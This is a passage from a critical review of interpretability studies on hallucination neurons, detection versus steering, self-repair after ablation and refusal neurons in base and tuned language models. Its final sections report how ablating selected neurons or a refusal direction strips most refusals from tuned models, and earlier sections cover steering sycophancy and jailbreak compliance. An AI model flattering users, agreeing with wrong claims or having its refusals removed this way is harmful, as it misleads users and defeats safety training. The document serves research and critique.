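For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, a probe could get nearly all of its score by distinguishing exam questions from research questions, which any few hundred neurons can probably do. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset of exam questions had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.61 for these two models. But the probes for Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 0.785 within each of the four datasets, so they must detect something about the individual question or answer.

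### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test for an effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran, and measured a "compliance rate" on four benchmarks. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, and 1 leaves them unchanged.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
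| FaithEval | A passage containing made-up facts, then a question about it | Answering as the passage says |
| Sycophancy | A user who doubts the model's correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a template designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 adds about seven to nine points. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a general tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. On this view, making up an answer is much the same behaviour as giving in to a sceptical user.

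They report no random-neuron control for these experiments, although they had one for detection. This is a serious gap, because tripling the activations of any set of neurons might make a model worse at spotting a false premise. Still, compliance generally fell when the neurons were turned down and rose when they were turned up, which general damage alone wouldn't be expected to cause. Not every curve followed this pattern. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell as the scaling factor increased.

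The selection also depended partly on the intervention. The researchers tried several values of λ and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They wanted to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. This is a mild form of the circular selection described earlier, because it tunes only one setting and most of the scaling benchmarks use other questions, though the sycophancy test includes some from TriviaQA. But because λ was chosen partly for good TriviaQA performance after suppression, that performance can't serve as evidence that the neurons are safe to remove.

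The step from hallucination to over-compliance is harder to defend. The model answered the question in all 2,000 training items, so the selection never compared answering with declining. The claim that these neurons govern compliance therefore rests entirely on the scaling experiments. None of the four benchmarks measures false answers to ordinary questions, which the neurons were chosen to predict. FaithEval treats following the passage as correct, so more "compliance" there may only mean that the model is following instructions.

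Gao and colleagues also argue that the neurons arise in pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions. Their classifiers still predicted false answers in the pretrained versions of all six models, and later training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This is evidence that the predictive signal exists early, but they did not scale the neurons in the pretrained models, so the results don't show whether the neurons affect behaviour at that stage.

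### Suppression compared with random neurons

Cavus and colleagues switched off or doubled the selected neurons and, as a control, intervened on random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
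| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy in both models, whereas it should have raised accuracy if they cause false answers. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy in both, which looks more like slight damage than control over hallucination. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost, and the remaining point equals five questions in 500.

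The paper reports that the drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma) using McNemar's test, which compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. But the test compared suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with intervening on random neurons, so it can't show that the selected neurons matter more than others. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the statistically significant drop.

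The direction of the effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the automatic judge counted refusals as wrong, so if suppression made the model say "I don't know" more often, as the over-compliance theory would predict, accuracy would fall even though the model was hallucinating less. Second, Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with a positive one, so the suppressed set may have included neurons that are more active during true answers. Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the intervention harmed the model's general abilities.

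Two other tests found no reliable effect on correctness. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons they had selected in three models and tested each model on 200 new questions in each of six domains. The hallucination rate rose by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), a net change of about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling the neurons' activations had no significant effect either, and changing random neurons had almost no effect.

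Vankadaru and colleagues steered their models at the layer where detection worked best. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008. The 95 percent interval for the difference just included zero (−0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering. Some of those tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could easily have missed an effect. Pooled training is a problem here too, because neurons that distinguish exam questions from research questions would be poor targets for correcting answers.

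These results are evidence that switching off a few neurons won't make a model more accurate. They are weaker evidence about over-compliance. Switching off a neuron won't teach a model a fact it doesn't know. At best the model will stop guessing, and a multiple-choice test may give it no way to do so. A better experiment would count true answers, false answers and refusals separately, with random neurons as a control.

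### Why a sparse probe picks one neuron over its twin

Even a clear effect would not establish localisation, because the L1 penalty can lead the classifier to select one of two neurons with similar activations and drop the other. Suppose two neurons have identical scores on every answer, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty is the same whether all the weight goes on one neuron (|2| + |0| = 2) or is split evenly (|1| + |1| = 2). But if one neuron's scores are 1 percent larger, a weight of about 1.98 on that neuron gives the same output with a smaller penalty, so it gets all the weight and the other gets none. A slightly different set of questions could reverse the choice.

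A squared (L2) penalty instead favours splitting the weight between two similar neurons. The penalty is 2² = 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 1² + 1² = 2 if each has half. If the two penalties rank different neurons highest, the sparse list may be an arbitrary selection from groups of similar neurons.

Cavus and colleagues built this comparison into a protocol of five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons.

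| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the set have a partner with correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Overlap between selections from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overlap with the top neurons under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Intervention on random neurons in the same layers | A similar effect | Accuracy 0.482, against 0.472 for the selected set |
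| Overlap between selections from different datasets or models | Close to zero | 4, 1 and 0 shared neurons for the three pairs of datasets |

The overlap for resampled data is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either. A value of 0.47 for sets of ten means that about six neurons appear in both. This is far more than chance would give, but about four of the ten neurons still change with the sample, so the list is a weak basis for saying that hallucination happens in these ten neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same average overlap, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds.

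The correlation result needs more caution. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many *unselected* neurons have equally close partners. If most do, the figure of 19 in 22 is typical of MLP layers rather than specific to these neurons. CETT may also inflate the correlations, because all scores in a layer share a denominator and so tend to rise and fall together.

Comparing datasets gives the clearest evidence against a unique location. The neurons selected for search questions did not overlap with those selected for BioASQ, yet a classifier trained on the search questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Different sets of neurons can therefore predict the same errors. One neuron, 4146 in layer 16, was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further work but did not ablate it on its own. They also propose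 intervening on neurons that correlate closely with the selected ones. If this had the same effect as intervening on the selected neurons, there would be little reason to single out the original list.

### A more stable selection for false citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied made-up academic references in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They looked for separate neurons behind errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the codes that identify publications). To deal with the instability, they combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60 percent of the runs. No neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels.

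They then switched off each field's neurons and checked the references that the model wrote. These are the percentages of correct entries in the field that each set was meant to affect:

| Field | Neurons selected | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
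| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

This is the most encouraging result for hallucination neurons so far, since the scores for titles and authors both improved by more than six points. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so sampling error alone is around four points on each title figure. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons had a p-value of 0.062. Much of that advantage comes from the random condition, where switching off a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the title score by 16 points. That drop is surprising because random neurons mattered so little in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments.

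The neurons were not specific to their fields either. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2 percent, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Year accuracy improved most, to 54.5 percent, when the title neurons were off, and fell slightly when the year neurons were off.

Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest causal evidence. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut title accuracy from 76.3 to 4.7 percent, author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 percent, so the model had almost entirely lost the ability to write correct references. They tested random neurons only by switching them off, so we don't know whether quadrupling the activations of any 224 neurons would have done the same.

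## Invented entities in Gemma 2: detection without control

The H-Neurons were hard to interpret because trivia questions that a model gets wrong differ in many ways from those it gets right. Questions about things that don't exist are simpler, because any specific answer to them is made up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test whether the signals that detect an invented entity also control the model's response to it.

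The experiment used 50 questions about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 matched questions about real ones. The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Without any intervention, it made up an answer to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

### Six detectors

Galeone and colleagues tried six ways of telling the two groups apart from the model's internal state, and all of them worked.

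| Detector | Where | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the entity's input embedding | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | Layer 5 onwards | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| One MLP neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented entities, 0% of real ones |
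| Uncertainty about the next token | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. The probe was tested on questions left out of its training, and with 50 prompts per group, the best of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons would typically reach only about 75 percent accuracy by chance.

A confound is more plausible. The first detector in the table uses only the input embedding, so it works before the model has computed anything. Names like "Norlandia" probably break into unusual word fragments, and any layer that keeps different fragments distinct will preserve that difference, as the random networks described earlier did. Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names also appear less often in text, so the head may be responding to how familiar the name is.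 The model could still use familiarity to decide whether to answer.

### What happened when they intervened

Galeone and colleagues ablated the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the groups, about 5 percent of that layer, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Amplifying the sparse autoencoder feature by up to 50 times didn't change its refusals either, though the model no longer answered two questions about real entities correctly.

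The difference in means did worse. It separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues suggest that the difference captured how the prompts were built. Some of those variations in construction may make a confident answer more likely.

Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the model's output weights. Each token has a vector in the final weight matrix, and the model scores the token by how well the residual stream lines up with that vector. Adding a token's vector to the stream therefore makes the token more likely. They averaged the vectors of cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The resulting direction separated invented from real entities, and steering along it cut fabrication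 from about 70 to about 40 percent without causing any refusals on the 50 questions about real entities.

So at least one of their detecting directions controls the behaviour to some extent. They still treat it as weak compared with a refusal direction built in the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot", but their own comparison shows little difference. On 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 times without steering, 17 times with the detecting direction, and 16 times with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. With a mixture of the two, rotated 15 degrees from the detecting direction towards the refusal direction, it refused 18 times.

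They then tried the mixture on harder questions whose wording gives no clue that the subject is invented, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" Refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. This is a useful result, but they didn't run the unrotated direction on the same questions. The mixture is only 15 degrees from that direction (a cosine of 0.97), so we can't tell whether the rotation helped.

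### A feature that does control refusal in the same model

The negative results must also be reconciled with earlier work on Gemma 2 2B. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the base model about real basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they computed the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones, and picked the feature with the best score across all four entity types.

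This is selection by separation, and it found a feature that controls behaviour. When they added the feature's direction to the chat model's residual stream, the model refused almost every one of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. The second result is more convincing, because the vector added in the first was very large, about twice as long as the residual stream. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

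The two studies may disagree because they intervened at different depths. Ferrando and colleagues found that the best features appear from around layer 9, and that the unknown-entity direction disrupts later attention heads that would otherwise fetch facts about the entity. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22. When they removed all attention from layer 17 onwards in another experiment, the model still answered 95 percent of real questions correctly, so it had evidently fetched the facts by then. A feature in layer 22 would act too late to interfere, and neurons in layer 15 would act almost too late.

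### Code fences, where one direction does both jobs

For a positive case, Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma to answer simple sums in JSON, a data format that starts with a curly bracket. The model always wrapped the JSON in a code fence, a marker made of three backticks, unless the prompt told it not to. They subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for the curly bracket.

This single direction separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences on 100 percent of queries. All the answers remained correct and all the JSON was valid. Adding any of 100 random directions, or any of ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens, had no effect.

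These controls are good, but the case is easy. The direction is the difference between the two candidate tokens, and it is applied just before the model chooses between them. Adding it raises one token's score relative to the other almost directly, and detecting the format at that depth is close to reading the next token in advance. Galeone and colleagues also built a format direction from the difference in means, and it was nearly perpendicular to this one, so even for code fences more than one direction detects the format.

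### What the angle can tell us

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine within about 1/√2304 = 0.02 of zero.

Galeone and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) between the detecting direction and the refusal direction. They found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and nearly identical values in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. They regard this consistency as characteristic of the gap between what a model detects and what it does.

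Their word lists suggest a less interesting explanation. Both directions are averages of token vectors, and three tokens appear in both. "I" is on the promoted side each time and "The" on the subtracted side each time, while "It" changes sides. The detecting direction uses ten tokens with weights of 1/5 or −1/5, and the refusal direction eight with weights of 1/4 or −1/4. If all token vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine would be

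(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The numerator sums the contributions of the three shared tokens, and 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two directions. Real token vectors are not perpendicular, so the match with 0.12 may be partly a coincidence. But the same lists would give a similar figure in any model, however it handles invented entities.

Galeone and colleagues rejected using the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions to predict which behaviours a detecting direction can steer. When the detecting direction is built from activations, this cosine is close to chance for both code fences and fabrication, although only the fences are easy to steer. There is also no single detecting direction, since the difference in means and the vocabulary direction both separate the entities almost perfectly but have a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Llama 3.2 1B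 has a cosine of 0.20, similar to Gemma's, yet it refused every question about an invented entity. They propose testing instead whether the direction that controls the behaviour also detects it, which it does with an AUROC near 1 for code fences but only about 0.7 for refusal.

A perfect detector can be nearly perpendicular to a direction that controls the behaviour. For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, x and y, and n is noise that varies from prompt to prompt.

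| Entity | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | n | n/10 |
| Invented | 1 + n | n/10 |

A probe that computes x − 10y outputs 0 for every real entity and 1 for every invented one, because it uses y to cancel the noise. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is 84 degrees from the probe's direction, (1, −10). If refusal depends only on x, a push of length 1 along the difference in means raises x by 1, while the same push along the probe's direction raises it by about 0.1. Most of the second push changes y, which has no effect on refusal.

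Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on real models. They built a series of directions running from one that corrects for noise, like the probe above, to the plain difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far to ignore that variation. They adjusted every push to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This removes a weakness of the multilingual BERT comparison, where the coordinates with the largest differences also received the largest shifts. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, they compared the best detecting and best steering directions at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction either matched the best detecting direction or was closer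 to the difference in means.

Other results also count against using separation or angles to predict how well steering will work. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe directions that detected which values a text emphasised were no closer to the steering directions than random directions would be. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

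### Three readings of the null ablation

Ablating 500 neurons may have changed nothing because the model doesn't use them, because other components carry the same information, or because later layers make up for the loss.

Galeone and colleagues' other measurements favour the second. The residual stream already separated the entities perfectly at layer 5. An MLP only adds to the stream, so removing neurons in layer 15 leaves what earlier layers added. The signal also grows in later layers. Along the vocabulary direction, the gap between invented and real entities reaches 49.8 by layer 25. The MLPs contribute 42.3 of this, nearly all of it in layers 18 to 25, which each add roughly 5 to 7. The model could therefore depend heavily on this information without needing layer 15 for it.

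They also removed the detecting direction from the residual stream, and the model's next-token prediction for "Norlandia" stayed the same. This is a stronger test than ablating neurons in one layer, but it removes only one of the many directions that separate the entities. The prediction is also a poor measure, because the model's first token was "Nor", which could begin either "Norlandia is a fictional country" or a made-up answer.

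The value chosen for the ablation may matter as well. Galeone and colleagues don't report theirs, but zero is the usual choice. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a formula for what a replacement value v does to a neuron's signal:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on two paired prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. A λ of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with the activation on the other prompt.

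Suppose one neuron has activation 3 on an invented entity and 1 on a real one, and a second neuron has the reverse. On the invented entity, zeroing the first neuron gives λ = −2, which is past its real-entity value. Zeroing the second gives λ = 2, which is further from its real-entity value than before. If the two neurons have equal and opposite effects on refusal per unit of activation, zeroing both changes refusal half as much as setting both to their real-entity values would. If the effects are still opposite but the second neuron's is three times as large, the changes cancel, even though both neurons affect refusal. A set of 500 discriminative neurons may well contain both kinds. Setting each neuron to its value on a matched real entity would avoid this problem, for the same reason that shifting worked better than zeroing in multilingual BERT.

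### Self-repair

Compensation by later layers is well documented, even in networks that were not trained to withstand ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score (logit) of the correct next token. If that effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such repair in several families of models on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete.

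Part of it comes from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything else counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

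Another part comes from neurons that normally work against the head. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by only 0.3x without any other component switching on to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls neurons and other small components of this kind counterweights, and proposes them as the explanation for self-repair in general.

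The evidence for this comes from four models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the preference for the correct verdict. As the researchers gradually moved these neurons' activations towards their values on the opposite statement, the effects of 68 out of 81 later components changed in a straight line, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. A backup that switches on only after a failure would show a bend instead. This is good evidence for one task, but the researchers chose components whose output was visibly about truth or falsity, so they could have missed other kinds of repair. Looking for neurons that separate prompts also worked here, since the researchers first noticed the one or two central neurons by how sharply their activations differed between true and false statements.

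*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost complete repair in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying. It normally prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

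Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much a component's ablation effect grows once the main components are removed. This measure identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model. They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and the same lack of effect when ablated alone.

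Similar tests would clarify the result in Gemma. If other neurons carry copies, ablating them together with the original 500 should change the model's refusals. If later layers compensate, holding their outputs at their original values during the ablation should reveal the effect. Gong and colleagues did this with the backups in GPT-2, and the preference for "Mary" fell sharply. Measuring the scores of refusal words, as well as whether the model refused, would also help, because partial repair can leave an effect too small to change the answer.

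### Parietal neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have long argued about a null result of this kind. When a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking left or right, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire more as evidence for one choice builds up. This made LIP a leading candidate for where the decision forms.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They measured each neuron's choice probability, the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from the neuron's firing when the stimulus is the same. Then they silenced part of each area with a drug.

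| Area | Average choice probability | Fall in sensitivity to motion after silencing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (p = 0.16) |

Silencing LIP, the area that better predicted the monkeys' choices, did not measurably change those choices. The drug had worked, because it silenced the recorded neurons and made the monkeys choose targets on the affected side less often in a separate task where either choice was allowed. Katz and colleagues found no signs of compensation within sessions, across sessions or from the other half of the brain. They suggested that LIP's activity may reflect the decision without producing it, but they did not rule out that other areas had made LIP unnecessary.

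Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger intervention in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They first mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared after 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the earlier study, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

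This changes how we should read the earlier null result, but it doesn't restore the original theory. The monkeys became biased against one side, while the effect on their sensitivity to the evidence was inconsistent. This shows that LIP influences choices, but not that it accumulates the evidence for them. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* reviews a different line of experiments, in which silencing LIP impaired the evaluation of task-relevant stimuli.

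The brain can compensate even for suppression of MT, the area with the clear effect. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing small groups of MT neurons with light biased monkeys' choices. The effect weakened over each session and was largely absent when the stimulus and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

The parallel with transformers is only partial, because a language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can't gradually learn to manage without a set of neurons as the monkeys did. Any compensation has to happen within a single run, through copies of the information or later components that respond immediately. But Jeurissen and colleagues' main lesson applies to both, as it does to the OR gate: a component can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it.

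### Risk choices, abstention and sycophancy

Steering avoids some of these problems because it adds a signal instead of removing one, but it can also fail to control behaviour when detection succeeds. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied an effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett found a direction at layer 18 that distinguished open from settled outcomes, including in new prompts. They then steered along it while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, whereas a direction that controls risk-taking would raise bets one way and lower them the other.

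They also show that a raw correlation can mislead. Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction had bets 84 francs higher, but after they controlled for the prompt's subject, the amount of money and other features, the difference was 5 francs and no longer significant. The null steering result is less surprising given that the language models they tested didn't reproduce the human pattern, so there may have been no link between settled outcomes and risk for the direction to control.

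Steering had a more positive result for abstention (declining to answer). Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each, and computed the difference in means between questions the model never answered correctly and those it answered correctly at least once. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering was equally strong in both cases, so how well a direction appears to control abstention can depend on which errors a researcher includes. The study also shows that steering with a difference in means can increase abstention when questions are labelled by the model's own answers rather than by whether the entity is invented.

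Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found a closer match between detection and control. They studied three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong (for instance, that 18 − 12 is 5), agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. They included only questions the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the difference-in-means direction for each behaviour detected it with an AUROC above 0.9. Adding or subtracting that direction changed that behaviour strongly and the other two very little.

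The separation of flattery from agreement is convincing, because flattery could have risen when they increased wrong agreement, and it didn't. The separation of the two kinds of agreement is less convincing. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so a single direction for agreeing with the user would produce the pattern they report. Adding it would raise only wrong agreement, since correct agreement was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower only correct agreement, since wrong agreement was already near zero. Better evidence comes from a further test in which they removed the other behaviours' directions from each steering vector and the effects persisted. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were also almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, and nearly perpendicular by layer 25, at about 0.07. Steering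 began to work at around layer 20, after the directions had started to diverge.

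## Refusal neurons before and after fine-tuning

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces the tuned model that people talk to. Herring and colleagues report, roughly, that some neurons separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well before and after this further training, but that ablating them changes refusals only afterwards. If so, neurons can separate the prompts about equally well whether or not they affect refusals.

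### Eight pairs of models

They studied the base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each of the 16 models they selected the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons with the largest difference in means between harmful and benign prompts. They then ablated those neurons and used a keyword classifier to count refusals on a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests. These are the percentages refused:

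| Model | Base, unchanged | Base, ablated | Tuned, unchanged | Tuned, ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 8.1 | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.1 | 3.0 | 72.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.1 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.1 | 11.1 | 92.9 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.2 | 16.2 | 82.8 | 13.1 |
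| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.4 | 21.2 | 65.7 | 5.1 |

Ablating the neurons sharply reduced refusals in every tuned model. The ablated models still wrote without much repetition, and their average score on a test of general knowledge stayed within a point of normal. In the base models, changing the neurons mostly changed the content of the answer. Herring and colleagues conclude that the base model already has neurons that tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and that tuning turns this structure into a mechanism for refusing.

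The inference rests on three assumptions, all of which have problems: ablation really has no effect on refusal in base models, its effect in tuned models is specific to the selected neurons, and the separation is similar in both kinds of model.

### Few refusals to remove

If a model refuses 2 percent of requests, no intervention can lower that by more than 2 percentage points. This floor effect makes most of the base models uninformative. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a small replication of a related experiment, set a threshold in advance and gave no verdict on any model that refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. Gemma 3 1B, which refused about 40 percent, fell below that threshold, as would all eight base models here.

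Refusals fell after ablation in seven of the eight base models, and the average went from 12.1 to 8.1 percent, although Herring and colleagues write that ablation "produces no change in refusal behavior" in base models. The largest fall was from 35.4 to 21.2 percent in Qwen2.5 72B, the base model that refused most. With about 100 prompts, that drop would have a p-value of roughly 0.03 if the two sets of answers were independent. This is modest evidence of a change, since it is the largest of eight, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that there was none.

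We can partly correct for the floor by using log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no lower limit. In the tuned Qwen2.5 72B, the fall from 65.7 to 5.1 percent is a change of −3.57 in log odds. The same change would have taken the base model from 35.4 to 1.5 percent, but its actual change was −0.71, about a fifth as large. The tuned 7B model's change would have taken its base model from 20.2 to 0.8 percent, but the base model fell only to 16.2. So the floor does not explain the whole difference, and ablation does seem to have a weaker effect before tuning in the larger Qwen models. We can learn almost nothing from the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, because the base model refused about four requests before ablation.

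### Adding refusals instead

Trying to make a base model refuse avoids the floor effect, because refusals have plenty of room to rise. Herring and colleagues amplified the neurons in base models and report that this never produced a refusal, but they illustrate this with a single question, "How do I pick a lock?", in two small models. That question is also on their published list of eight harmful prompts for selecting neurons.

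Other researchers have made base models refuse by adding a direction to the residual stream. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trying many layers and token positions and keeping the most effective direction. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent. Adding it raised refusals of *harmless* requests from 1 to 59 percent. A researcher who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the direction had little to do with refusal. (The floor is not the whole reason, since 17 points of possible reduction went unused. The direction seems to be sufficient for many refusals without being necessary for most of them.)

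Tuning changed the mechanism in this model. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with the tuned model's. The tuned model normally refused 98 percent of harmful requests. It still refused 95 percent after the researchers removed the base model's direction, but only 1 percent after they removed its own. This fits the idea that tuning gives a model a new way to refuse, but not the idea that the base model had no way to refuse.

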